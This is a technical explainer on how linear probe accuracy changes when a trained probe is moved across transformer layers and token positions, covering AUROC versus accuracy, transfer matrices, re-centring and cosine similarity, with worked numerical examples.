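# How Probe Accuracy Changes When a Probe Is Moved Across Transformer Layers and Token Positions

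## Probes, layers and token positions

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is favourable, from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. Researchers train the probe on activations from one layer of the model and at one word or punctuation mark. Probe transfer means applying the trained probe, without further training, at a different layer or position in the text. Sometimes the probe works about as well there, but sometimes its accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and occasionally it falls lower, so that the probe sorts the two classes backwards. How far a probe can move before it fails is evidence about whether the model encodes the property the same way throughout or keeps changing the encoding.

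### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result on top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

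h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the residual stream at layer l and F, a different function at each layer, is what that layer contributes. Applying the rule ten times gives h(20) as h(10) plus ten additions, so the vector at layer 20 still contains the vector at layer 10 as one of its terms.

Because every layer adds to the same vector, its length never changes, so a probe trained at layer 10 can always be run at layer 20, though its output there may not be useful. Each layer takes its input from this residual stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. An attention head, one of the components inside a layer, typically works with only 64 or 128 of the stream's thousands of dimensions, so two heads can easily use parts of the space that do not overlap. Information stays in place by default, but Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components clear space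 by subtracting what an earlier layer added. A model could therefore represent "this statement is true" along one direction at layer 10, copy it to another by layer 20 and erase the original. Belrose and colleagues call this sort of change with depth representational drift.

The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every layer's weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. But the same rotation has to apply to all layers, which is why it makes sense to compare directions between two layers of one model. Two models trained separately don't share a coordinate system in this way.

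Each token has its own residual stream, and attention heads carry information between these streams. In the models covered here, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a probe at a given position can draw only on that token and those before it. For example, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, gave a Greek-English model sentences with a relative clause in one of two word orders and tried to classify the order from the model's activations. On tokens up to and including the word that opens the clause, their classifiers performed at chance at every layer, but on later tokens they succeeded from the early layers onward.

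### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects labeled texts, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, called the training site. The probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number that sets the decision threshold. Training finds values of w and b that give high scores to examples of one class and low scores to examples of the other. Only the component of h along w affects the score, so a layer can add any vector orthogonal to w without changing the probe's output.

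Probes are usually trained with logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b to make the known labels as probable as possible while penalising large weights. The main alternative, the difference-in-means method, needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of each class and uses the difference between the two averages as w.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions even on clean data. Suppose a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not perpendicular. The unrelated feature then affects any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel this effect. The difference in means makes no such correction, and it points along the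 truth direction because the unrelated feature averages out over the two classes. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the classes (a table of how the coordinates vary together), the difference in means is μ⁺ − μ⁻ and the corrected direction is Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

The correction helps on data like the training data, but it also ties the probe to the covariance of its training site, which may differ from that of another site. There is evidence that this hurts performance when probes move between models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that, after such a move, difference-in-means probes scored 0.97 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, while logistic regression probes scored 0.91. A heavier penalty on the weights brings logistic regression closer to the difference in means, but tuning the penalty for accuracy at the training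 site tends to leave it too light for transfer. This evidence doesn't establish whether the same is true between layers of a single model, though the choice of training method probably matters there too.

### What held-out accuracy shows

A probe may have 4,096 weights and only a few hundred training examples, so it can fit its training set perfectly without learning anything useful. Researchers therefore score it on examples held out of training. The probe's native accuracy is its held-out score at the layer and token position where it was trained, and this is the baseline for judging whether moving the probe lowers its accuracy.

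High held-out accuracy at the site where a probe was trained shows that a linear classifier can recover the property there, or something that correlates with the property in the test data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos held out whole families of prompts together with their counterparts, but the probes still flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in a second dataset, because they had learned to detect the appearance of harm as well as harm itself.

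High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model prefers. Their probe for Qwen-3.5-122B predicted preferences slightly better than their probe for Gemma-3-27B (correlations of 0.946 and 0.874). They then added each probe's direction to the activations to push the model towards one of two tasks. This shifted the probability of choosing the task by 0.94 in Gemma but only 0.06 in Qwen. The Qwen test was a pilot on ten pairs of tasks, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

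The choice of metric matters more when a probe is moved than when it is tested where it was trained. Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold, so it depends on b. Average activations differ between layers, so moving a probe can shift all its scores up or down together. The probe may then put every example in one class and get 50% right on a balanced test set, even if it still ranks the examples perfectly. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the classes in reverse.

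The Greek experiment shows how badly accuracy can mislead. Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and applied it to earlier layers. Over a run of early layers it labelled 98.0% of the sentences with the standard word order as standard, and also 99.3% of those with the other order. Its accuracy was 49.3%, which looks like coin-tossing. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5, so the scores did carry information about word order, with the sign reversed. (This probe took four summary statistics of the activations as its input instead of the full vectors, so it illustrates the behaviour of the two scores better than it does the geometry of the residual stream.)

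### Retrained probes, cosine similarity and frozen probes

Papers on probing often plot accuracy against depth. The curve usually comes from training a new probe at every layer, so it shows where the property is linearly readable, but not whether the probes at two layers resemble each other. Zacharopoulos and colleagues point out that probing each layer separately does not distinguish a signal that weakens from one that changes format.

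A second measurement is the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of probes from different layers. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and computing it requires no test data. The remaining option, and the only one that measures transfer, is to train one probe, freeze it, and score it on activations from other sites.

Gilg and colleagues ran all three on Gemma-3-27B, scoring probes by the correlation between predicted and actual preferences. Retrained probes already reached about 0.6 at layer 2 and rose smoothly to a peak of 0.825 at layer 32. The cosines show that this rise involved more than one signal, since probes from layers 2 to 17 were close to perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59, although both groups predicted preferences. Frozen probes showed the same division. A probe from any layer from 26 onward predicted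 well at any other layer in that range, but probes moved between the early and late parts of the network did poorly.

Cosine similarity and transfer agreed in that case, but cosine similarity has been a less reliable guide to other kinds of transfer. When Tsatsos moved probes from a base model to its fine-tuned successors at the same layer, the difference-in-means direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) moved truth probes between subject areas. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 98% for a version that gives more weight to the directions in which the activations vary most.

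Freezing a probe means freezing its preprocessing too. Many probes first rescale each coordinate using its average and spread in the training data. Tsatsos carried those values over to the new model along with w and b. Recomputing them at the test site would change the effective direction of w, which would be a mild form of retraining.

### The transfer matrix

The frozen-probe design comes from neuroscience. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) presents the temporal generalization method for electrode or magnetic-sensor recordings of brain activity. Researchers train a decoder (the neuroscientists' word for a probe) on the signal at one moment after a stimulus, test it at every other moment, and repeat this for every training moment. If the brain holds the information in a stable pattern, each decoder works for as long as the information lasts,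 and high scores fill a square in the table of results. If the information passes through a chain of different patterns, each decoder works only briefly, and the high scores lie near the diagonal.

Two recordings can look identical when the decoder is retrained at each moment, yet differ completely in this table. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 skilled typists and could decode the letter being typed over a span of 1.1 seconds, but a decoder trained at the keystroke worked for only about 280 milliseconds. Reversals also occur in brain data. King and Dehaene describe a decoder for an image's position that was trained when the image appeared and fell below chance when the image vanished. They left the reason for such reversals as an open question.

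In a transformer, layers or token positions take the place of moments. The result is a transfer matrix with a row for each training site and a column for each test site. The AUROC values below are invented.

| Trained at | Tested at layer 8 | Tested at layer 16 | Tested at layer 24 | Tested at layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Layer 16 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
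| Layer 24 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Layer 32 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The diagonal (0.85, 0.93, 0.95, 0.92) holds the native scores, which are the same numbers a curve of retrained probes would show. Each row is a transfer curve, which shows how one fixed probe scores at every test site. The probe from layer 24 scores 0.88 at layer 16 and 0.91 at layer 32 but only 0.55 at layer 8. A native probe scores 0.85 at layer 8, so that layer does contain the information, but in a form that the layer 24 probe doesn't detect.

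In the top right corner, the probe from layer 8 has an AUROC of 0.31 at layer 32. A positive example there outscores a negative one only 31% of the time, so flipping the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.69. Flipping the scores behind the 0.52 beside it would not help, because that ranking is close to chance. The table is also asymmetric. Moving a probe from layer 16 to layer 32 gives 0.66, while moving one from layer 32 to layer 16 gives 0.79. Cosine similarity can't capture this asymmetry because it assigns a single number to each pair of probes. Belrose and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a real layer-by-layer matrix for probes that predict the model's next token.

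Different processes can produce the same transfer matrix. Simulations in *Temporal evolution of Neural Codes* gave indistinguishable matrices for signals that only grew stronger and signals that recruited new units. This is a good reason to report the angle between probes alongside their transfer scores.

### How wide is a transfer band?

The transfer band of a probe is the unbroken range of test sites around its training site where it keeps most of its native score. There is no standard threshold for "most". Zhang and colleagues measured the width between the points where a decoder's score falls to half its maximum. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* used how long a decoder stays above chance, and *The Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Phoneme Encoding in Aging and Aphasia* used the width of above-chance clusters in the matrix. A drawback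 of above-chance rules is that the band widens as the test set grows, because with enough examples even an AUROC of 0.52 becomes statistically significant.

A workable rule for AUROC is that the moved probe must keep at least 80% of the amount by which its native score exceeds 0.5. In the invented table, the probe from layer 16 has a native score of 0.93, which is 0.43 above chance. Keeping 80% of that margin, or 0.344, puts the cut-off at about 0.84, and the probe's band runs from layer 16 to layer 24. A 50% rule lowers the cut-off to about 0.72, which layer 8 narrowly meets. The band therefore covers two tested layers under the first rule and three under the second, so a band width means little without its threshold.

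## Why a probe loses accuracy when it is moved

A transfer band ends where a frozen probe's score drops below a cut-off. Several different changes in the activations can cause that drop, and some of them do not change how the property is encoded. A linear probe turns each activation into a single number, so we can work out how each kind of change affects the score.

### How later layers change the score

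Take a probe with weights w and offset b, trained at layer l. The residual stream at a later layer m is h(m) = h(l) + u, where u is the sum of everything that the layers in between have added. At layer m the frozen probe gives

w·h(m) + b = [w·h(l) + b] + w·u

Moving the probe adds w·u to each example's score. If w·u is the same for all examples, every score shifts by the same amount. If its average differs between the classes, the gap between their average scores widens, shrinks or changes sign. If w·u varies within a class, it usually spreads that class's scores out, though it can also cancel some of their existing variation.

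Signal detection theory has a standard measure that combines the gap and the spread, the separation d′. Let Δ′ be the difference between the class averages at the test site, and Σ′ the covariance of the activations within each class there. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δ′, and the scores within a class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣ′w), so

d′ = w·Δ′ / √(wᵀΣ′w)

The offset b drops out. To get from d′ to AUROC, compare a random positive example with a random negative one. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of the same width, the difference between the two scores averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, in units of the spread within a class. The probability that this difference is above zero is

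AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. With two classes of equal size, the best threshold lies midway between the averages and gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2). Any other threshold gives less. Real scores follow bell curves only roughly, so both formulas are approximations.

Between two token positions the first equation fails, because each token has its own residual stream, but the formula for d′ still holds.

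### A worked example with two layers

Suppose that at an early layer the class averages are 2 units apart along one axis, and the activations within each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Later layers keep this difference, add a second class difference of length 4 along a perpendicular axis, and raise the standard deviation to 1.5. The class averages at the late layer are √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47 units apart, and difference-in-means probes from the two layers have a cosine similarity of 2/4.47 ≈ 0.447.

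| Trained at | Tested at | d′ | Accuracy at the best threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | Early layer | 2.00 | 84.1% | 0.921 |
| Late layer | Late layer | 2.98 | 93.2% | 0.982 |
| Early layer | Late layer | 1.33 | 74.8% | 0.827 |
| Late layer | Early layer | 0.89 | 67.3% | 0.736 |

At the late layer, the classes are still 2 units apart along the early probe's direction, w. The probe's d′ falls from 2 to 2/1.5 = 1.33 only because the scatter has grown. The new class difference is perpendicular to w, so it doesn't affect the early probe, but it raises the accuracy available at that layer to 93.2%, leaving the moved probe's 74.8% further below what is possible. The late probe does badly at the early layer because most of its weight lies along the second axis, where the early layer has scatter but no class difference. Along the late probe's direction, the early layer has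 a class gap of 0.894 units and a scatter of 1.

A moved probe must keep 80% of its native margin above an AUROC of 0.5. At the late layer, the early probe needs an AUROC of 0.837 to meet this rule and gets 0.827, so the layer falls just outside the probe's band, even though the model still encodes the original signal exactly as before.

### When only the average shifts

If the later layers also move both classes 2 units in the positive direction along the early axis, the class averages shift from −1 and +1, measured from the early probe's threshold, to +1 and +3. With the old threshold, the probe classifies 97.7% of the positive examples correctly but only 25.2% of the negative ones, for an accuracy of 61.5%. Its AUROC is still 0.827.

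Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, give the general formula. If μ is half the gap between the classes, σ the scatter and δ the shift, the error rate at the old threshold is

½[Φ(−(μ + δ)/σ) + Φ((δ − μ)/σ)]

which comes to 38.5% for μ = 1, σ = 1.5 and δ = 2.

The shift also hurts transfer from the late layer to the early layer, where the late probe gets 61.9% accuracy with its own threshold. Forward and backward transfer now look equally poor by raw accuracy, although their AUROCs are still 0.827 and 0.736, respectively.

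In an extreme real example, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*) trained 243 probes on a transformer trained on Sudoku to detect whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box. They fitted the probes at the token that ends the list of clues, then applied them unchanged as the model filled in the grid. The share of cases in which every probe in a group was correct fell steadily towards zero, but the AUROC of the middle-layer probes stayed at 1.0. As the grid fills up, nearly every digit is present nearly everywhere, so a threshold fitted to a sparse grid no longer works. Someone who measured only accuracy could have wrongly concluded that the model no longer encoded this information.

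Refitting only the threshold, using a few labelled examples from the test site, can detect this kind of failure. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tried this on artificial data with known damage. A large shift cut accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550 but left AUROC at 0.804, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead shrank the signal along the probe's direction, AUROC fell to as low as 0.670, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy.

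A probe that recovers its lost accuracy may still be little better than always guessing the more common label. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On new data where "ready" was the rarer label, accuracy with the old threshold was on average 0.23 lower than with the best possible one, and eight labelled videos were enough to close 92.7% of that gap. But even the best possible threshold beat always answering "not ready" by at most 0.028. The probes did rank the videos somewhat better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.76, but accuracy barely reflects this when one label is so much more common than the other.

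Varshney also recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones, example by example, which needs no labels. A pure shift gives a slope of 1 and a perfect fit. In the artificial data, shrinking the signal lowered the slope to 0.69 or 0.45. The fit matters as well as the slope, because added scatter can leave the slope unchanged. In the worked example, if the extra scatter is independent of the early probe's old scores, the slope at the late layer is exactly 1, but the old scores explain only about 62% of the variance in the new ones.

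### Re-centring

Re-centring removes a shift common to all activations without using labels. The researcher either subtracts each site's average activation from the activations at that site or moves the threshold to the average score at the test site. This changes accuracy but cannot change AUROC.

Re-centring relies on an average estimated from a sample, so if the shift is small enough, the correction adds more error than it removes. Jhawar and Wang prove that each sample size n has exactly one break-even point, at a shift of roughly √(μ² + σ²)/√n. For the early probe at the late layer, with 100 unlabelled examples, the break-even shift is 0.18 units. A shift of 2 units is far larger, so re-centring would bring the probe's accuracy back close to 74.8%.

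Re-centring can reduce accuracy if the class proportions differ between sites. Suppose nothing has shifted, but 80% of the examples at the test site are positive. The average score then lies 0.6 units closer to the positive class, and re-centring moves the threshold there too. In the worked example, this would cut the early probe's accuracy at the late layer from about 75% to about 66%. Jhawar and Wang point out that the best threshold lies closer to the negative class than the original one, because positive examples have become more common. The class proportions in the Sudoku grid change in a similar way as it fills, so re-centring could reduce accuracy there too. The problem is easy to avoid between layers, because a balanced set of examples stays balanced at every layer.

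Some papers re-centre their data and others don't, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. Marks and Tegmark centre their data and leave out the bias b, so a shift in the average can't lower their transfer accuracy.

### Growing noise and changing length

More scatter along w lowers both AUROC and accuracy, and changing the threshold cannot undo this. On its own, scatter pushes AUROC towards 0.5 but never below it. The scatter need not be random. For example, if later layers add something to the score that depends on the topic of the text, that variation is noise for a probe meant to detect truth.

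A shift in scores that varies from example to example can lower AUROC, unlike a shift common to all examples. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes five safety probes that scored AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test set, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs of prompts. The prompt that should have scored higher in each pair usually still did, but not reliably higher than prompts in other pairs. This would be consistent with each pair having its own shift, though the paper leaves the cause open. Thresholds refitted on other matched pairs still left error rates of 0.229 to 0.329, so the old threshold was not the only problem. These probes were tested on new texts at their original layers, but the same arithmetic applies when a probe is moved to another layer.

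A uniform change in the length of the activations has the same symptoms as a shift in their average. If every activation doubles in length, the gap and the scatter both double, so d′ stays the same. But the offset b doesn't double, so the old threshold ends up in the wrong place unless the activations were already centred on it.

The last layer needs particular care because some software stores it on a different scale. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) found that the average length of the activations in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28. The software library had applied the model's final normalisation only to the last stored state. This normalisation rescales each vector by a different amount, so it can also change the ranking of examples. A sudden drop in transfer at the final layer may come from this step alone.

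### New, erased and reversed class differences

The worked example showed that new class information in a perpendicular direction does not reduce an early probe's accuracy. Such information does explain why late probes fail at early layers, where the model has not yet computed the signal they depend on. If later layers only added new information, probes would transfer well to later layers but poorly to earlier ones.

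However, the preference probes that Gilg and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-27B did badly when moved in either direction. A shift shared by all inputs can't be the reason, because the researchers scored the probes by correlation, which ignores such shifts. Either the later layers cancelled the early signal, or they added so much variation along the early directions that they obscured it. The transfer scores don't distinguish these explanations, but measuring the gap w·Δ′ and the scatter √(wᵀΣ′w) separately at each layer would, because cancellation shrinks the gap and added variation increases the scatter.

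A moved probe can fall to an AUROC of 0.5 because the signal along w cancels or because the information is erased. If the signal cancels, w·Δ′ is zero, but a probe trained at the test site may still do well along another direction. If the information is erased, Δ′ itself is zero. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if the classes have the same average, the best linear predictor ignores the activation and gives every example the same output. A non-linear classifier might still succeed. The native probe's accuracy at the test site distinguishes the two cases.

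AUROC falls below 0.5 only when d′ is negative. In the worked example, the later layers would have to subtract more than the 2 units of class difference that the early probe relies on. If they subtract 3, the remaining difference is −1, so d′ is −1/1.5 and the AUROC is 0.319. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components subtract the output of earlier ones, which could make d′ negative if they subtract too much, but the algebra doesn't show that this happens.

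The sign can also reverse because the texts change. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, while negated versions of those statements separated in the opposite direction. The two directions were perpendicular in later layers and eventually aligned. They suggest that the early layers represent something like a close association between a city and a country, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". A probe trained on the plain statements at an early layer would then rank the negated ones backwards, even at the same layer. This explanation does not apply when only the layer changes. The relation between the labels and the content of the texts is then fixed, so the reversal has to come from what the layers added.

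### Why forward and backward transfer differ

Suppose the scatter σ is the same in every direction. If θ is the angle between the moved probe's direction w and the class difference Δ′ at the test site, the moved probe has a separation of |Δ′| cos θ / σ. A difference-in-means probe trained at the test site has a separation of |Δ′| / σ, so the moved probe's separation is exactly cos θ times as large. If the moved probe is also a difference-in-means probe, cos θ is the cosine similarity between the two probes.

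In the worked example, the moved probe keeps 44.7% of the native d′ at the test site in both directions (1.33 of 2.98 going forward and 0.89 of 2.00 going backward). The accuracies differ (74.8% forward and 67.3% backward) because the classes are better separated at the late layer. An asymmetric transfer matrix therefore doesn't prove that the geometry is asymmetric. Some of the asymmetry may only reflect that one layer is easier to read than the other, and dividing each moved probe's d′ by the native d′ at the test site removes that part.

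Unequal scatter produces an asymmetry that this division can't remove. Suppose a coordinate carries no class information and has a scatter of 1 at the training site. A probe might give it a small accidental weight, say 0.05 compared with 1 on the useful axis, and lose almost no accuracy there. If the coordinate's scatter is 100 at the test site, that weight adds noise with a scatter of 5 to the scores. With a gap of 2 and a scatter of 1 on the useful axis, d′ falls from 2 to 0.39 and accuracy from 84.1% to 57.8%, even though the cosine similarity between this probe and the ideal one is 0.999.

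A probe trained where that coordinate is large would have learned to give it almost no weight, so it would lose no accuracy when moved to a site where the coordinate is smaller. But a probe can also come to rely on large coordinates. Belrose and colleagues found two such outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B, and saw higher losses when they trained on a layer with the outliers and tested on one without them.

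### When cosine similarity predicts the loss

For general scatter, the best direction at the test site is w* = Σ′⁻¹Δ′, and the share of the separation that the moved probe keeps is

wᵀΣ′w* / √(wᵀΣ′w · w*ᵀΣ′w*)

This is a cosine similarity that weights directions in proportion to how much the activations vary along them. When the activations vary equally in all directions, it is the same as the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine that predicted how well Ying and colleagues' truth probes transferred used the same kind of weighting, which probably explains why it predicted transfer better than the ordinary cosine did.

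In tests on real models, predictions based on the ordinary cosine were too low in some cases and too high in others, by varying amounts. Tsatsos, who derives the equal-scatter rule, compared its predictions with the results of moving safety probes from four base models to their distilled versions. Based on the angles, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the available separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. With instruction-tuned successors, the share was sometimes above the prediction and sometimes below it. Each figure is uncertain by around 10 to 20 percentage points, so the pattern is suggestive at most. AUROC also greatly understates the loss when scores are high. In Llama-3.1-8B's distilled successor, the probe lost about 12% of the separation, but its AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.930 for a native probe.

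A probe can transfer well even with a much lower cosine similarity. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports using a fitted rotation to move probes between models. The moved probes, which predict a property of mathematics problems, kept about 95% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, although their cosine similarity with the native probes was only about 0.13. Weight on directions where the activations hardly vary changes the angle between two probes but barely affects their scores.

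The training method affects how much of this weight a probe has. Inverting the covariance, as logistic regression does approximately, makes the weights large in directions with little scatter. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* compared probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe trained with almost full covariance inversion had a native AUROC of 0.853, which fell to 0.602 after the move. A difference-in-means probe fell from 0.873 to 0.824. A partly corrected probe had the highest native AUROC, 0.931, but scored 0.813 after the move, slightly below the difference-in-means probe.

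Sampling error sets another limit on what cosines can show. Two probes trained at the same layer on different examples don't point in exactly the same direction, so some of the angle between probes from different layers has nothing to do with the layers. Varshney gives a formula for difference-in-means probes with equal scatter. If n is the number of examples per class, d the number of dimensions and ρ the distance between the class averages in units of scatter, then directions estimated from two halves of the data have an expected cosine of about

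1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

With 512 examples per class, 4,096 dimensions and ρ = 3, the expected cosine between directions estimated from two halves of the data is 0.22. The two directions would look nearly unrelated even though they estimate the same one. For harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Varshney measured ρ between 33 and 61, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine of at least 0.98. Covariance-corrected probes are much less stable. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports cosines of 0.08 to 0.18 between partly corrected directions from two halves of the training data, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for the difference in means.

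A cosine of 0.3 between the probe directions at layers 10 and 20 could reflect a real change in the encoding or a small training set. Training a probe on each half of the data at each layer and comparing the two directions shows how high the cosine could have been. A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate the raw cosine. In one of Tsatsos's models, raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, but they stayed close to 0.82 after each coordinate was divided by its standard deviation.

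### How to test a moved probe

A sound test uses the same held-out examples at every site. This keeps class proportions and example difficulty fixed, and lets researchers compare scores example by example. No held-out example should appear in any site's training set, because an example used to train the layer 10 probe is not a fair test of that probe at layer 20.

Different versions of one example should all go in the training set or all go in the test set. Yen's training data contained each question twice, once with a passage that contradicted the model's memory and once with a passage that didn't. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The test version was then a near-copy of a training example with the opposite label, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 0.56. Someone who didn't notice the split pairs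 might have reported the 0.244 as evidence of a reversed encoding.

Diagnosing why a moved probe loses accuracy requires at least three scores: accuracy with the old threshold, accuracy after re-centring, and AUROC. If re-centring restores the accuracy, the average probe score has shifted. If AUROC has also fallen, the gap between the classes' average scores or the spread within each class has changed, and reporting the gap and spread separately shows which. Fitting a linear map between the layers before applying the probe is a different test, because the map can undo a change of direction that a frozen probe would reveal.

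A moved probe's score should also be compared with what a meaningless probe would score. The usual control trains probes on shuffled labels, and a second one uses random directions. In Yen, the probe trained on contradictory passages was moved to a new task and a new token position, where it was supposed to detect claims in which the model had replaced an altered date in a biography with the true one. Its AUROC reached 0.98 at layer 28, but with only 170 claims in the comparison, 95% of random directions at that layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at layer 28, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. In a related comparison, the probe's scores of 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11 were within the range for random directions, even though they look like strong below-chance transfer.

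Repeating the experiment with several random seeds shows how stable the scores are, but it can't replace the comparison with random directions. Yen regenerated the test claims five times, and the AUROC at each layer varied with a standard deviation of at most 0.025, even at layers where the probe did no better than a random direction, because any fixed direction scores much the same each time on similar data. Repeated splits of one dataset also overstate the certainty of a result if their training sets overlap. In Tsatsos's design, any two of the eight splits share six of their seven training groups, so Tsatsos warns that the error bars are too narrow.

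Reporting the whole transfer curve is safer than reporting a single layer that did well in training. In Yen's data, probes from layer 20 were more accurate than probes from layer 28 on their original task (0.88 against 0.82), but less accurate on the altered dates (0.63 against 0.98).

The transfer curve should appear alongside the native scores at the test sites, because a moved probe can score higher than it did at its original site and still fall short of a probe trained at the new one. When Tsatsos moved a probe from Qwen2.5-14B to its instruction-tuned successor, AUROC rose from 0.899 to 0.926, but a probe trained on the successor reached 0.951. The property had become easier to read in the new model, and the old probe captured only part of the improvement. The same thing can happen between layers when a probe moves to one where the property is clearer, so the shortfall may grow even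 when the transfer curve is flat or rising.

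## Measured transfer between layers

Researchers have measured full layer-by-layer transfer matrices in three language models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and the results differ considerably. In Pythia 12B, a probe tends to lose more accuracy the further it is moved. In Gemma-3-27B, probes from a little over half of the network are interchangeable. In a Greek-English model, a probe from the late layers ranks sentences backwards when applied to early layers, though that result depends heavily on how the researchers built the probe's inputs.

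### Next-token predictions in Pythia 12B

A language model makes its prediction by normalising the last layer's residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the same operations to earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In effect, it applies a last-layer probe to each earlier layer without retraining it.

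The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it fails on several later models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the last token the model had read. Part of the problem was a shift common to all inputs. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

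The tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a vector b(l) and a matrix A(l) at each layer l. The vector removes the shared shift, much as re-centring does, and the matrix can rotate and rescale directions.

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l)h(l) + b(l))

Training adjusts A and b so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, so it needs no labelled examples. The trained lens is a probe with about 50,000 outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary.

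Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each layer of Pythia 12B and tested each lens at the other layers. They define the transfer penalty from layer l to layer l′ as the cross-entropy loss of the layer l lens at layer l′, minus its loss at layer l. Cross-entropy is high when the lens gives the right answer a low probability. Penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers.

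The penalty compares a moved lens's loss with its loss at the layer where it was trained, not with the loss of the native lens, the one trained at the test layer. Because the next token is easier to predict from later layers, this lowers the penalty for forward moves and raises it for backward moves. Suppose the native losses are 4.0 at layer 10 and 3.5 at layer 15, and each lens does 0.3 worse than the native one when moved to the other layer. The layer 10 lens then scores 3.8 at layer 15, a penalty of −0.2, while the layer 15 lens scores 4.3 at layer 10, a penalty of 0.8. The penalties differ by 1.0 even though both lenses fall short of the native lens by the same amount.

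The real matrix is also asymmetric, and Belrose and colleagues link this to Pythia 12B's two outlier dimensions. But the outliers are present from layer 5 onward, so every move from a layer with them to one without them is also a move backwards, which raises the penalty even without outliers. The outliers probably contribute, but the penalties alone don't show how much.

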